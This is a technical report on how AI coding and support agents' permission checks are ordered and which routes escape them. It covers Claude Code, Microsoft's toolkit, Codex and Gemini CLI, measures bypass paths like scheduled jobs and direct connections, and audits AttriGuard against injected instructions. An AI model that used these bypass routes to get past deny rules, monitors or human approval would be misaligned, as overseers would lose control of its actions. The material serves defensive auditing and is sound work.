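| `bypassPermissions`, refund | always | always | always | never asked | never asked |
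| `bypassPermissions`, refund, with an ask rule for the tool | always | always | always | never asked | always |

The supervisor isn't consulted in three of these configurations. In `dontAsk` mode, the shop refuses the refunds, and customers will complain within a day. With the tool in `allowed_tools`, or in `bypassPermissions` mode, the shop pays the refunds, so nobody has a reason to complain.

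Real deployments need more rows for auto mode, plan mode and subagents. Auto mode has its own evaluation order, which Anthropic documents separately. Plan mode sends some calls to auto mode's classifier and others to the callback. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, inherit `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `plan` from the main session even if their own definition sets a different mode. If the main session is in `default` or `dontAsk`, they run in the mode set in their definition, except that Claude Code never applies `bypassPermissions` from a subagent's definition.

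Mods can change the table more drastically. A mod, which is a component a plugin may contain, can answer a permission question after the hooks have run. If the machine has managed settings, or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, a mod's approval doesn't override denies, prompts or the callback by default. Anthropic states that without either, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook blocked, and the harness then doesn't consult the callback. Only the login the session actually uses counts, so a session that runs on an API key isn't an Enterprise session even if an Enterprise login is stored on the machine. Many SDK applications run on an API key. An auditor should therefore check for plugins before assuming that deny rules marked "always" in the table decide the outcome.

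The sandbox can also cancel a check. When Claude Code's sandbox is on with its default settings, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if an ask rule covers the whole `Bash` tool. Anthropic treats the sandbox boundary as a substitute for that prompt. A narrower ask rule, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers a prompt.

### A warning about callbacks that receive no calls

A callback that never runs raises no error, so the TypeScript SDK tries to detect the problem in advance. When it constructs a query, it can emit a Node.js process warning with the code `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED`. This happens when the developer has supplied a `canUseTool` callback and has either set `bypassPermissions` mode or included a bare tool name, such as `Read`, in `allowedTools`. In the second case, the warning lists each bare name. The warning doesn't block anything or change any setting.

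Anthropic names three things that the warning misses:

- Entries with a condition, such as `Bash(ls *)`, even though matching commands skip the callback.
- `acceptEdits` mode, which approves file edits before the callback.
- Allow rules from settings files, which the SDK's check can't see.

The shop is most likely to overlook the settings files. Its developers write and test the callback, and the support team later allows the refund tool in a settings file that the SDK loads. Requests then stop reaching the supervisor's queue, although the code hasn't changed and no warning appears. A hook that returns "allow" has the same effect and doesn't trigger the warning either, nor does `dontAsk` mode, which never calls the callback. The SDK emits the warning only once, when it constructs the query, so a switch to `bypassPermissions` later in the session presumably produces none.

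The warning can also appear when nothing is wrong. A developer may have listed `Read` because file reads need no review, in which case Anthropic advises leaving the configuration alone. The warning is therefore only a reason to check the table, and starting without it is weak evidence that the callback works.

Anthropic directs developers to use a `PreToolUse` hook for any check that must cover every call. No earlier step can approve or deny a call, so the hook runs even for calls that an allow rule, `acceptEdits` or `bypassPermissions` would approve, and its deny blocks them. The hook is better suited to blocking calls than to approving them, because a later rule can overrule its "allow". It can still miss calls if its matcher omits a tool, and if it crashes, the call continues by default.

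The hook should hold the automatic vetoes, and the callback should hold the questions that only a person can answer. The shop wants its classifier to read every refund, and it does so in the hook. But if the hook also sent every call to the supervisor, the 10,000 reviews a month would return.

### One permission page at three dates

Anthropic has published at least three versions of the SDK's evaluation order. *SDK Permissions* gives the November 2025 version, which Anthropic had revised by March 2026.

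| Date of the copy | Documented order |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hooks, deny rules, allow rules, ask rules, permission mode, callback |
| March 2026 | Hooks, deny rules, permission mode, allow rules, callback |
| November 2026 | Hooks, deny rules, ask rules, permission mode, allow rules, callback |

The position of the ask rules matters most. Suppose a developer allows `Bash(git *)` but adds an ask rule for `Bash(git push *)`, so that the agent can use git freely but must ask before pushing. In the November 2025 order, the allow rule matches first and the push runs without a question, whereas in the November 2026 order, the ask rule matches first and the push goes to the callback. The March copy omits ask rules from its list of steps, so someone who read only the list would conclude that they play no part, but a later passage about `bypassPermissions` places them before the mode check.

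The swap between allow rules and permission mode, by contrast, changes no decision in `bypassPermissions` mode. If an allow rule matches, the call runs in either order. The swap changes only which step approves the call, and so whether a log would show the allow rules in use.

The description of hooks changed too. In March, hooks could "allow, deny, or continue to the next step", which suggests that an "allow" skips the remaining checks. The November 2026 copy explicitly rules this out. In March the SDK also loaded no settings files unless the developer asked for them, but by November it loaded a project's settings by default. An application that upgraded with no change to its own code could start applying deny and ask rules that had had no effect for months. It is unclear from these copies whether Anthropic changed the software or corrected a faulty description of it. The way to find out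 is to run a call whose result depends on the order of the checks, such as the `git push` above, on the pinned version.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

The Claude Agent SDK has one order, which its maker fixes. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of packages for enforcing policies on agents built with various frameworks, lets the builder choose how to settle conflicts. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, defines four strategies:

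- `DENY_OVERRIDES` and `ALLOW_OVERRIDES` work like deny-overrides and permit-overrides. If several rules return the winning verdict, the one with the highest priority supplies the reason.
- `PRIORITY_FIRST_MATCH`, the default, takes the verdict with the highest priority, whether it is an allow or a deny.
- `MOST_SPECIFIC_WINS` prefers a rule for one agent to a rule for everyone, and uses priority to break ties.

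A builder who selects `DENY_OVERRIDES` may not get that behavior, because the strategy has to choose among competing verdicts and the draft's evaluation procedure produces only one. The procedure sorts the rules by priority, stops at the first match and leaves the rest unevaluated. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* avoids this problem in its examples by building the list of verdicts by hand and passing it to a separate resolver.

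The gap is clearest in the toolkit's Rust package. In version 3.2.2, a developer can create the engine with a strategy, but the function that evaluates an action never reads that strategy. Microsoft's code checks the rules in file order and returns at the first match. It also ignores the rules' priorities, although according to the comment on that field, higher values come first. If the shop creates the engine with `DenyOverrides` and loads a file that first allows `refund.issue` and then denies `refund.*`, the engine permits the refund. An auditor who saw only the constructor would record the wrong combining rule in the trace.

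Some rules in the package also permit calls, although their names suggest that they only restrict them. A rate limit of three refunds a minute returns "allow" for the first three and ends the evaluation, so if it runs before a rule that denies refunds, three forbidden refunds a minute go through. Even the separate function that does apply the strategies can let a call skip required human approval. Under `DenyOverrides`, it returns a deny if it finds one and otherwise takes the verdict with the highest priority, so an allow can override a lower-priority rule that requires approval.

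The Rust engine permits every call when no policy is loaded. Microsoft documents this behavior in the code and tests for it. If the policy file is missing or malformed, the loading function returns an error, but an application that ignores the error keeps running with no policy. The draft specification requires an engine to deny calls when it fails to load a policy, and it lists Rust among the languages that must conform. An operator can prevent this by having the application call `is_loaded` and refuse to start if it returns false.

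The toolkit's integration with Strands Agents, an agent framework, takes the opposite approach. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an order in which deny policies come first and a match ends the evaluation. Next come "steer" policies, which send the agent guidance instead of blocking it, and then allow policies, where the first match permits the call. If nothing matches, the integration denies the call. A rate limit here is a condition on an allow policy, so it is checked after any deny policy for the same tool. Once the agent has made five calls, the allow policy stops matching and the integration denies further calls by default.

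| | Draft specification | Rust package 3.2.2 | Strands integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of evaluation | Highest priority first | Order of the file | Deny, steer, allow |
| Separate allow and deny rules both match | Higher priority wins | Earlier rule wins | Deny wins |
| Nothing matches | The policy's default, which is allow unless the author changes it | Allow | Deny |

A trace therefore needs to name the package as well as the toolkit. Even within one package, a default deny may never take effect. Microsoft's tutorial includes a production policy called `strict.yaml`, whose default is to deny. It blocks code execution and shell access by name, and refuses calls that exceed limits on tokens, number of calls or uncertainty. A lower-priority rule audits every call with a non-empty tool name, which in this toolkit means permitting and logging the call. Under first match, any call to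 a named tool runs unless an earlier rule refuses it. If the shop adopted the file, `issue_refund` would run although nobody had approved it, and the default deny would apply only to calls with no tool name.

The same audit rule keeps external policy engines from running. The toolkit can consult Cedar or Open Policy Agent, another general-purpose policy engine, but in Microsoft's draft it does so only if none of the toolkit's own rules match. If a security team wrote its vetoes in Cedar, the harness would never check them for any named tool.

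`strict.yaml` could also refuse every message. According to Microsoft's tutorial, the toolkit's middleware for the Microsoft Agent Framework gives the policy engine the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming flag and a message count, but no tool name, token count or confidence score. The draft specification treats a condition on a missing field as false, so none of the file's rules would match, and the default deny would stop every message. This conclusion is based on the documentation, and a single test could confirm or refute it. Because missing fields can change a check's result, the list of checks needs to record what input each one receives.

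### Denies that a team cannot override

Large organisations want a central deny to hold whatever a team writes in its own folder. The toolkit loads policies from the folder an action concerns and from the folders above it, and a team's rule can replace a parent's rule of the same name. In April 2026, Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a record of a design decision, made an exception for denies. If a child rule would override a parent's deny of the same name, the toolkit drops the child rule, whatever its priority, and logs a warning. The toolkit's developers reasoned that a team could otherwise cancel an organisation's ban with one line in a settings file. They accepted that this made the toolkit less flexible, since a team with a legitimate need for an exception has to ask whoever owns the parent policy.

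According to the record, no policy in a subdirectory can weaken such a boundary, but the May draft allows it in two cases. The protection depends on the rules' names. Suppose the organisation denies `delete_resource` at priority 200 in a rule called `no-delete`. If a team allows the same tool at priority 300 in a rule also called `no-delete`, the toolkit drops the team's rule. If the team calls its rule `dev-cleanup`, the toolkit under the draft adds it to the merged list and sorts by priority, so the team's rule matches first and permits the deletion. Elsewhere in the draft, a deny from any source blocks the action. This contradicts first match, so an implementer has to choose between them.

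A team can also write `inherit: false` in its policy file. Under Microsoft's draft, this setting excludes all policies from the folders above, including deny rules. An auditor would need to test whether a released package behaves this way, but can quickly search the policy files for `inherit: false`.

Claude Code protects central denies more simply. It gathers the rules from every settings file and checks all the denies before any allow, so a rule's name and source don't matter. Rules have no priority numbers, so a team can't raise one to override a central deny.

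Microsoft has announced that the toolkit's next version will adopt the Agent Control Specification as its policy language, which will change the order of its checks. The specification's control layer first runs any configured classifiers, then passes their results to the policy engine for a verdict. As with Cedar, an early allow rule could then no longer cause the harness to skip a classifier. Any trace of the present version will need redoing after the upgrade.

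### Agentao, Codex and Gemini CLI

Agentao is a research runtime for agents that work on local files. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, set out its decision procedure as an algorithm, which makes the exits unusually easy to mark. The runtime returns allow, prompt or deny:

1. If a built-in safety check finds the call dangerous, deny.
2. If the session is read-only and the tool isn't, deny.
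3. If any deny rule for this run matches, deny.
4. Go through the host application's rules and return the outcome of the first match.
5. Go through the rules of the current permission mode and return the outcome of the first match.
6. If the tool's description requires confirmation, prompt. Otherwise, allow.

Steps 1 to 3 can only deny, so stopping there never permits a call that a later check would have refused. The host's rules are the first that can end the evaluation with a permit, and a permit there skips the later check of the mode. Agentao's planning mode is supposed to prevent file writes. Read-only mode has its own check in step 2, but planning mode has no equivalent and apparently relies on the rules in step 5. If so, a host rule that allows file writes would permit them even in planning mode. An application developer can avoid this by adding a deny rule for the run, since those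 rules come before the host's.

The table should also have a column for the last step. If the shop registered `issue_refund`, wrote no rule for it and forgot to mark it as requiring confirmation, Agentao would allow refunds in any mode that isn't read-only and has no rule mentioning them. Plugins can add hooks that deny a call or turn an allow into a prompt. Jin and colleagues don't describe any way for a hook to loosen a decision, and their algorithm doesn't show where the hooks run. They present no quantitative evaluation, so the algorithm is evidence of the design but not of how well the software follows it.

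According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when several rules match a command, Codex applies the most restrictive, so a developer can add rules in any order without hiding an earlier one. "Forbidden" overrides "prompt", and "prompt" overrides "allow". Codex also splits simple chains of commands and checks each part separately, so permission for `git add` doesn't cover `git add . && rm -rf /`. If the script uses variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex doesn't split it and checks the whole invocation against the rules.

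An "allow" rule in Codex does more than one in Claude Code, however. It runs the command outside the sandbox and without a prompt, so one rule removes two later checks. In Claude Code's default, by contrast, the sandbox removes a prompt. A trace of Codex therefore needs a separate column for the sandbox, with "never asked" for every command that an allow rule covers. To fill in the table, a builder can run a few hundred typical commands through OpenAI's `codex execpolicy check`, which takes a command and a set of rule files and prints the decision and every rule that matched. OpenAI labels the rules experimental, which is another reason to record the version.

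Google's Gemini CLI uses numbers. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999 and belongs to a tier, and the harness adds a thousandth of the priority to the tier's base:

final priority = tier base + (rule priority ÷ 1000)

The matching rule with the highest score decides. As of August 2026, Google's *Policy engine* lists base scores of 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for the workspace, 4 for the user and 5 for the administrator. A rule's priority adds less than 1 to its base, so no rule can outscore one from a higher tier. For example, an administrator's allow at priority 0 scores 5.000 and beats a user's deny at priority 999, which scores 4.999. A user therefore can't forbid a tool that the administrator has allowed, but could in Claude Code, where a deny from any source wins.

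Gemini CLI's `yolo` mode approves all tools, much like `bypassPermissions`, but it does so through a high-priority rule among the built-in policies. That rule's score stays below 2, so a deny rule from the user or the administrator should still override it. In unattended sessions, Gemini CLI turns every "ask the user" verdict into a deny, so interactive and unattended runs need separate rows.

The workspace tier, meant for rules that a project carries with it, currently doesn't work. Google warns that policy files in a project's folder have no effect, and every cell for them reads "never asked". Other parts of the page seem to be left over from earlier versions. The text mentions three tiers, but the table lists five, and the worked examples score a user's rule at 3.100 and an administrator's at 4.020, which don't fit the current bases. A copy of Google's *Policy engine* from February 2026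 had only three tiers, with the administrator at 3. A builder who relied on the examples would expect an administrator's rule to score in the 4s, where the table now puts a user's rule.

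## Finding actions that no check sees

Tracing the order of the checks helps only with actions that cross an enforcement point. A refund that the agent sends from a shell script doesn't cross one. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), a paper about a runtime for coding agents, concludes that a permission gate must report which routes to an effect it covers.

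Suppose the shop's developers let the support agent set up a nightly job that retries failed refunds. The harness checks the command that creates the job, but the operating system's scheduler then starts the job each night, and the refunds go out without reaching the hook, the rules or the supervisor. The harness's log would still look complete, because every tool call in it has a verdict. To find the refunds missing from the log, someone has to compare it with a record that doesn't come from the harness.

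*guardscope* makes this kind of comparison for agents in general. It lists the routes an action can take, predicts which of them a given control can check, and compares the control's records with what the operating system's kernel observed.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

The researchers studied working harnesses to collect 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, then refined the list in discussion with two AI models. The list may be incomplete. For each path, they derived the outcome under eight placements of a check. The table shows three of these placements: a plain gateway (a proxy between the harness and tool servers it reaches over HTTP), the harness's own permission checks, and a check in the kernel.

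| Path | What happens | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process tool | A function in the harness changes only memory | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Direct operation | The harness process itself opens a file or connection | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Subprocess | The harness starts a shell or another program | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | The harness or a subprocess connects to something other than a tool server | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
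| Local intermediary | The agent's code contacts a helper on the same machine, which acts or relays the request | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| HTTP tool call | The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked |
| Piped tool call | The harness calls a tool server that runs as its child process | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Other local tool call | The harness calls a tool server over another local channel | bypassed | checked | checked |
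| Wrapped call | A tool's own code calls a tool server | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Delegation | The agent hands work to a sub-agent | depends | depends | checked |
| Scheduled job | The harness submits a task to a scheduler or similar service | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Background process | A process keeps running after its tool call has returned | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Parsed output | The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
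| Other protocol operation | The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool call, such as a document | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Reverse request | A tool server sends a request to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

*guardscope* counts an action as "bypassed" rather than "checked" if its channel crosses no enforcement point and nothing else blocks it. If a mechanism outside the policy blocks the channel, the action counts as "prevented". For example, if the shop put its agent behind a network filter that refuses outgoing connections by default, the agent couldn't contact the payment provider directly. The filter would stop both honest and fraudulent refunds, since no policy would have evaluated them.

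"Depends" marks outcomes that vary with the deployment. A gateway checks a wrapped call only if the wrapper sends the inner call through the gateway. Harness permissions cover a sub-agent if it shares the parent's dispatcher (the part of the harness that passes tool calls to tools) or inherits its settings. Yu tested inheritance in Metis, where a sub-agent gets a copy of the parent's permission gate and a filtered list of tools. With both protections on, the runtime blocked a prepared unauthorized action and hid all five tools that could have taken the sub-agent outside its limits. With both off, the runtime allowed the action and showed the tools. This was one prepared case on one runtime, so it doesn't establish whether sub-agents in other harnesses inherit protections.

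The plain gateway checks one path unconditionally, harness permissions check five, and the kernel position checks 13. The other five placements fall between having no checks at all and the kernel:

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends | Bypassed | What a check there can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Plain gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Contents and headers of requests to tool servers |
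| Gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | The same |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments and session, and the gateway's requests |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values, without the tool's name or the session |
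| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network endpoints and process history |

Direct operations, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, background processes and reverse requests bypass every check placed below the kernel. Stacking a gateway, harness permissions and a policy engine gives the checks more to inspect but leaves those five paths uncovered.

*guardscope* goes further and concludes that stacking these layers adds no coverage, but its table doesn't support that. Blocking direct connections would add coverage for a harness whose permissions miss them. The row for harness permissions plus a gateway also looks too pessimistic. The table marks wrapped calls and other protocol operations as "depends" for a gateway alone, but as "bypassed" when harness permissions are added. Adding a second check can't remove the first, so both should still be "depends", which would leave seven paths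 bypassed instead of nine.

### Comparing a control's records with the kernel's

The first stage of guardscope predicts a control's coverage from its source code. For each path, it identifies what the control would have to intercept and examines whether the code intercepts it. It then returns a verdict of checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and lists the files that support the verdict.

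Source code can be used to confirm that a hook exists, but it is much harder to confirm that nothing bypasses it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate for agent frameworks and a program that searches source code for calls that avoid the gate. The program can't follow calls whose target is chosen at run time or look inside third-party components, so the paper claims only that the search makes accidental bypasses harder. An auditor can use predictions from source code to decide where to look first, but still needs a run to reach a "checkable" verdict.

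guardscope's second stage is such a run. It sends a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness by replaying them, with no language model involved, so every run contains the same actions. Meanwhile, a sensor called Tracee records kernel events using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start the deployment and send one action that the loaded policy must deny. Begin measuring only when the enforcement point refuses it and the denial appears in the collected log.
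2. Replay the 15 actions. Tool calls carry an identifier, which the control copies into its decision record. The control learns the identifier from the call itself, so the software can detect an invented one.
3. Match the decision records with the kernel events. If an action left no decision record, recognize it by its target, such as a file chosen in advance.
4. Classify each action as checked and allowed, checked and denied, bypassed, prevented or indeterminate. Count a denial only if the kernel recorded no sign that the action took effect.

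The first step is the readiness test because a container can start before the control inside it is working, and any action replayed in the meantime would look like a bypass. In a live deployment, the same gap would let real actions through. The fourth step guards against the opposite mistake, which is to count a call as blocked because the control logged a denial, even though the call ran anyway.

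### What the runs found

The researchers ran all eight placements with a harness called Pi. They used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway and ActPlane as the kernel control. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight were file writes, process starts, direct network connections and attempts to read credentials.

The plain gateway evaluated only the calls to HTTP tool servers. When the researchers blocked direct connections, the kernel record showed that the two network actions had failed. With both harness permissions and a gateway, the checks evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

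The kernel run gave nearly the opposite result. ActPlane allowed six actions and denied one, a new process that it killed at startup. Eight actions bypassed it. Seven were the tool calls, and the other was a network message sent by UDP, a protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection. Missing UDP messages is a documented limitation of ActPlane's hooks. Only the UDP message escaped the checks in both runs. *guardscope* recommends combining harness checks with kernel monitoring, and this result supports that advice, although nobody ran the two together.

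A control in the kernel could therefore check at most 13 paths, and only if it had the right hooks. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, and the tested hooks produced no decision on any tool call. Hooks also have to load, and ActPlane's programs loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

The workload used only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct connections, HTTP tool calls and piped tool calls. The outcomes for the other 11, including every "depends", come from reasoning about the design. In the derived table, harness permissions check subprocesses, but in the runs with checks inside the harness, no check evaluated the process starts. The workload presumably started those processes directly from the harness, without a tool call, and so tested a different path. If so, no run tested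 whether harness permissions cover an ordinary shell command.

Some comparisons suggest that the results depend more on placement than on the harness. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi behind the plain gateway. Two types of processor also gave the same counts for the five placements tested on both.

A checked action may still have been decided wrongly. If the shop's hook approved every refund it received, guardscope would classify those refunds as checked. An action can also cross an enforcement point where a routing rule exempts it from a particular check. The runs included a few denials, but the researchers didn't test the controls against attacks, and they don't treat one successful denial as evidence that a policy is good.

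### More coverage, less detail

A check that covers more actions usually records less about each one. A check in the kernel could record that a process connected to the payment provider, but not the amount, the order number or the ticket, so a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund would look the same. It would also record processes unrelated to the agent, which someone would have to separate out. The shop's gateway could read the amount in a tool call, but a direct connection to the payment provider wouldn't pass through it.

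Zheng and colleagues provide data on how much this loss of detail matters. They took 2,116 statements from the instruction files of 64 software projects and classified 1,361 of them as policies for agents. Of these policies:

- 17% concern reasoning, communication or style.
- 38% require a check to read the contents of files.
- 29% can be decided from a single event, such as a command or a network connection.
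- 16% depend on the order of several events or on where data came from.

ActPlane's kernel hooks can enforce only the last two groups, which make up 45% of the policies. More than half of the policies would still need some other check, even if a kernel control covered every path. These figures come from coding projects, and a shop's policies would probably depend even more on the contents of a request.

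Many of the rules also need context before a kernel control can apply them. The kernel can't enforce "Run the tests before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent write such rules, since the agent has already read the project, but prevents it from loosening rules that a higher authority loaded first. In the developers' own benchmark, this design resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, and it slowed agent workloads by 1.9%. But a hijacked agent could write useless rules, so an auditor should rely only on rules loaded before the agent started.

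Builders who need details of each call can put the check where the harness dispatches tool calls. *Cordon* (2026) does this because the tool's name, arguments and destination are known at that point, and the call hasn't yet changed a file or sent a message. If a tool can't describe what it will affect, *Cordon* rejects calls to it or records the calls as boundary violations, so an auditor at least gets a list of what the check couldn't assess.

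### Are Claude Code's file tools unchecked?

According to guardscope's table, harness permissions do not check direct operations, and its example of a direct operation is Claude Code's `Read`, `Write` and `Edit` tools. If that were right, a developer's deny rule for a file of passwords would not stop the tool most likely to open it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, `Read` and `Edit` deny rules apply to the built-in file tools, and `PreToolUse` hooks run before every tool except `EndConversation`. When a tool opens an approved file, it also confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved.

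The disagreement seems to come from the definition of the path. *guardscope* describes a direct operation as one that the harness process performs with no dispatch for a permission check to inspect, but elsewhere it says that a direct operation involves a tool call. Claude Code's file tools run inside the harness process, but Claude Code checks the call first. A better example would be a file that the harness writes on its own, such as the startup writes that *guardscope* excluded from its results by doing a trial run first.

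The measurements don't settle the question either, because the researchers classified Claude Code from its documentation and never ran it. The unevaluated file writes in their results came from Pi. On the available evidence, an auditor should mark Claude Code's file tools as checked and use "direct operation" only for what the harness does without a tool call.

A short test can confirm this for a pinned version. The auditor creates a harmless file, adds a deny rule for its path and has the agent try to edit it with the file tool while a kernel sensor runs. If Claude Code refuses and the sensor records no write, the rule covers that tool. The auditor then has to repeat the test for the other tools, because access checks apply to individual tools rather than the whole process, as Li and colleagues found in three coding agents.

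The same documentation describes a real gap in deny rules for files. The rules also cover shell commands that Claude Code recognizes as file commands, but they don't cover a script that opens files itself. Anthropic refers developers to the sandbox for that case. In guardscope's terms, Claude Code checks the command that starts the subprocess, but only the operating system can check what the subprocess does.

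### Making an inventory

A builder can use the 15 paths as a checklist for a particular deployment:

1. **List the effects that matter.** For the shop, these include refunds, store credit and messages to customers. For each one, list every program and account with the credentials to cause it. A list of tools would leave out the nightly job.
2. **Go through the paths.** Note which ones could lead to each effect. If the agent can't start processes or hold the payment key, several drop out, and removing a capability that nobody uses is often cheaper than checking it.
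3. **Name an enforcement point for each remaining path,** and record what information it receives. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a paper on planted instructions that persist in always-on agents, provides a useful model. It assigns each kind of action to exactly one gate and denies any kind that isn't listed. A reviewer can then compare the code with the list instead of trying to verify a general claim that the system checks everything.
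4. **Ask suppliers what they don't cover.** HOL's *Non-coverage contract* states that its product's coverage depends on the harness, the version and the type of event. Such a page is the supplier's own account, so it can add gaps to the inventory but can't close any.
5. **Run a readiness test at each enforcement point.** Send a call that it must deny, and look for the refusal, the log entry and the absence of any effect.
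6. **Run one harmless action for each path,** and compare the decision log with a record that the control under test didn't produce.
7. **Deal with each gap.** Add a check, block the path or remove the capability. If the gap has to stay open, write down who accepted it.

The readiness test must do no harm if it fails. If the shop sends a $501 refund to check the $500 limit and the limit isn't working, the refund goes through, so the test should use the payment provider's test environment. It should also run at every start, because a control that worked yesterday may not have loaded today. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, if the sandbox can't start because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. A successful test shows only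 that the control denied one kind of call on one path at that moment, so a refused refund doesn't show that the sandbox is working.

For the sixth step, the kernel's record works well for files and processes on the agent's own machine. For refunds, the shop has a better source in the payment provider's ledger. The shop should give the agent's refund service its own key, so that the ledger separates its refunds from those that staff make by hand. If the ledger then shows 10,140 refunds under that key and the harness's log shows only 10,000 that it let through, 140 refunds took a path that no check covered. The ledger can't identify the path, but the inventory gives the shop a short list of places to look:

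| Route to a refund | Enforcement point | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `issue_refund` | Hook, rules and callback | Runs the readiness test at every start |
| A sub-agent calls `issue_refund` | The same, if the sub-agent inherits them | Repeats the readiness test from a sub-agent |
| A shell command contacts the payment provider | Shell permissions, which judge only the command's text | Moves the payment key to the refund service and blocks direct connections |
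| The nightly job retries a refund | None after the job has been created | Makes the job submit each retry to a service that applies the same checks |

The operating system can enforce an assumption about the third route by blocking connections. *Stop Means Stop* attaches kernel hooks to the agent's outgoing network traffic and permits connections only to the gate's address. The agent's code can then reach outside services only through the gate, even if a developer forgets to use the wrapper. The hooks don't restrict access to local files, and they can't check whether the gate's decisions are good.

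## Checking how one layer affects the next

An inventory shows which actions reach an enforcement point, but not how the checks behind that point affect one another. One check may determine which calls a later check receives, change the harness's state when it blocks a call, or reopen a route that another layer had closed. These interactions can let through calls that the builder expected the stack to stop, even when every check passes its own tests.

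### A strict review that most unauthorized calls skip

AttriGuard is a defence against instructions planted in text that an agent reads. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, audited it in August 2026. By their account, it tests whether a tool call would survive if outside text had less control over the agent:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. AttriGuard weakens the control of the outside text and obtains a reference call under those conditions.
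3. If the proposed call matches the reference exactly, it runs without further review.
4. If it doesn't match, it can go to a later review, which doesn't require an exact match and can block the call.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases, each with an authorized action and an unauthorized one that uses the same function. For instance, if the user asks for a transfer to Alice, the unauthorized action sends the money to someone else. They ran each kind of action through AttriGuard 240 times.

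| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 (29.2%) | 138 (57.5%) |
| Reached the later review | 169 (70.4%) | 101 (42.1%) |
| Blocked by the later review | 112 | 86 |
| Block rate among reviewed calls | 66.3% | 85.1% |
| Blocked overall | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

Judged alone, the review looks useful. It blocked 86 of the 101 unauthorized calls it received, and a smaller share of the authorized ones. But its contribution to the whole system is the share of calls that reach it multiplied by the share of those that it blocks:

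- Unauthorized: 42.1% × 85.1% = 35.8%
- Authorized: 70.4% × 66.3% = 46.7%

The overall rates are slightly higher because one call in each group took neither route and, judging by the totals, didn't run either.

Even if the review had blocked every unauthorized call it received, it would have stopped only 101 of the 240. To stop more, a developer would have to change the routing, but one who looked only at the review might try to make it stricter instead.

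These results don't show that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often than unauthorized ones. It blocked authorized actions 10.8 percentage points more often overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 points more often to 14.6 points less often. The 240 calls in each group are repeats of 24 cases, and the results varied by case. AttriGuard blocked the unauthorized action more often than the authorized one in 8 cases, less often in 12 and equally often in 4. The audit found no evidence that the full system favours authorized actions, although the later review does favour them.

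The planted text may have steered the reference too, which would explain why so many unauthorized calls matched it, but Ahad and colleagues say their data don't establish this. Authorized calls may often fail to match because they legitimately depend on outside text. For example, an agent paying Alice may have to look up her account number with a tool. In a separate test of a similar defence's scoring method, Ahad and colleagues moved one such value from the user's request to a tool's result and left the action unchanged. The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases.

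The review blocks two thirds of the authorized calls it receives, so sending it every call would not clearly be an improvement. A builder also can't assume that it would block 85.1% of the 138 unauthorized calls that skipped it, because those calls matched the reference and the reviewed calls did not.

The same multiplication applies to the shop's classifier. Suppose it catches 95% of hijacked refunds in tests, but half of all hijacked refunds are for $50 or less, so the allow rules approve them before the classifier runs. The classifier then stops at most 47.5% of all hijacked refunds.

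### An intervention that disabled the next audit

Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard with a live agent on 14 tasks. Each task had three versions, in which the outside text was clean, agreed with the user or conflicted with the user. They ran each version five times with AttriGuard on and five times with it off, for 420 runs in total. When the text conflicted with the user, the unauthorized effect occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it.

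In the version they tested, however, an AttriGuard intervention could disable the next audit. When AttriGuard intervened and returned a batch in which every relevant tool result was empty, the resulting internal state made the harness run the next batch of tool calls without the usual audit. A batch with both empty and ordinary results didn't have this effect.

Of the 210 runs with the defence on, 44 entered that state, and 22 of those then executed tool calls in it. The 210 runs included 168 privileged calls, which are calls whose effects need the user's authorization. Eighteen of these (10.7%) ran without the audit, all directly after an intervention of this kind. Of those 18 calls, 15 did what the user had authorized or something equivalent, two produced the unauthorized effect, and one did neither.

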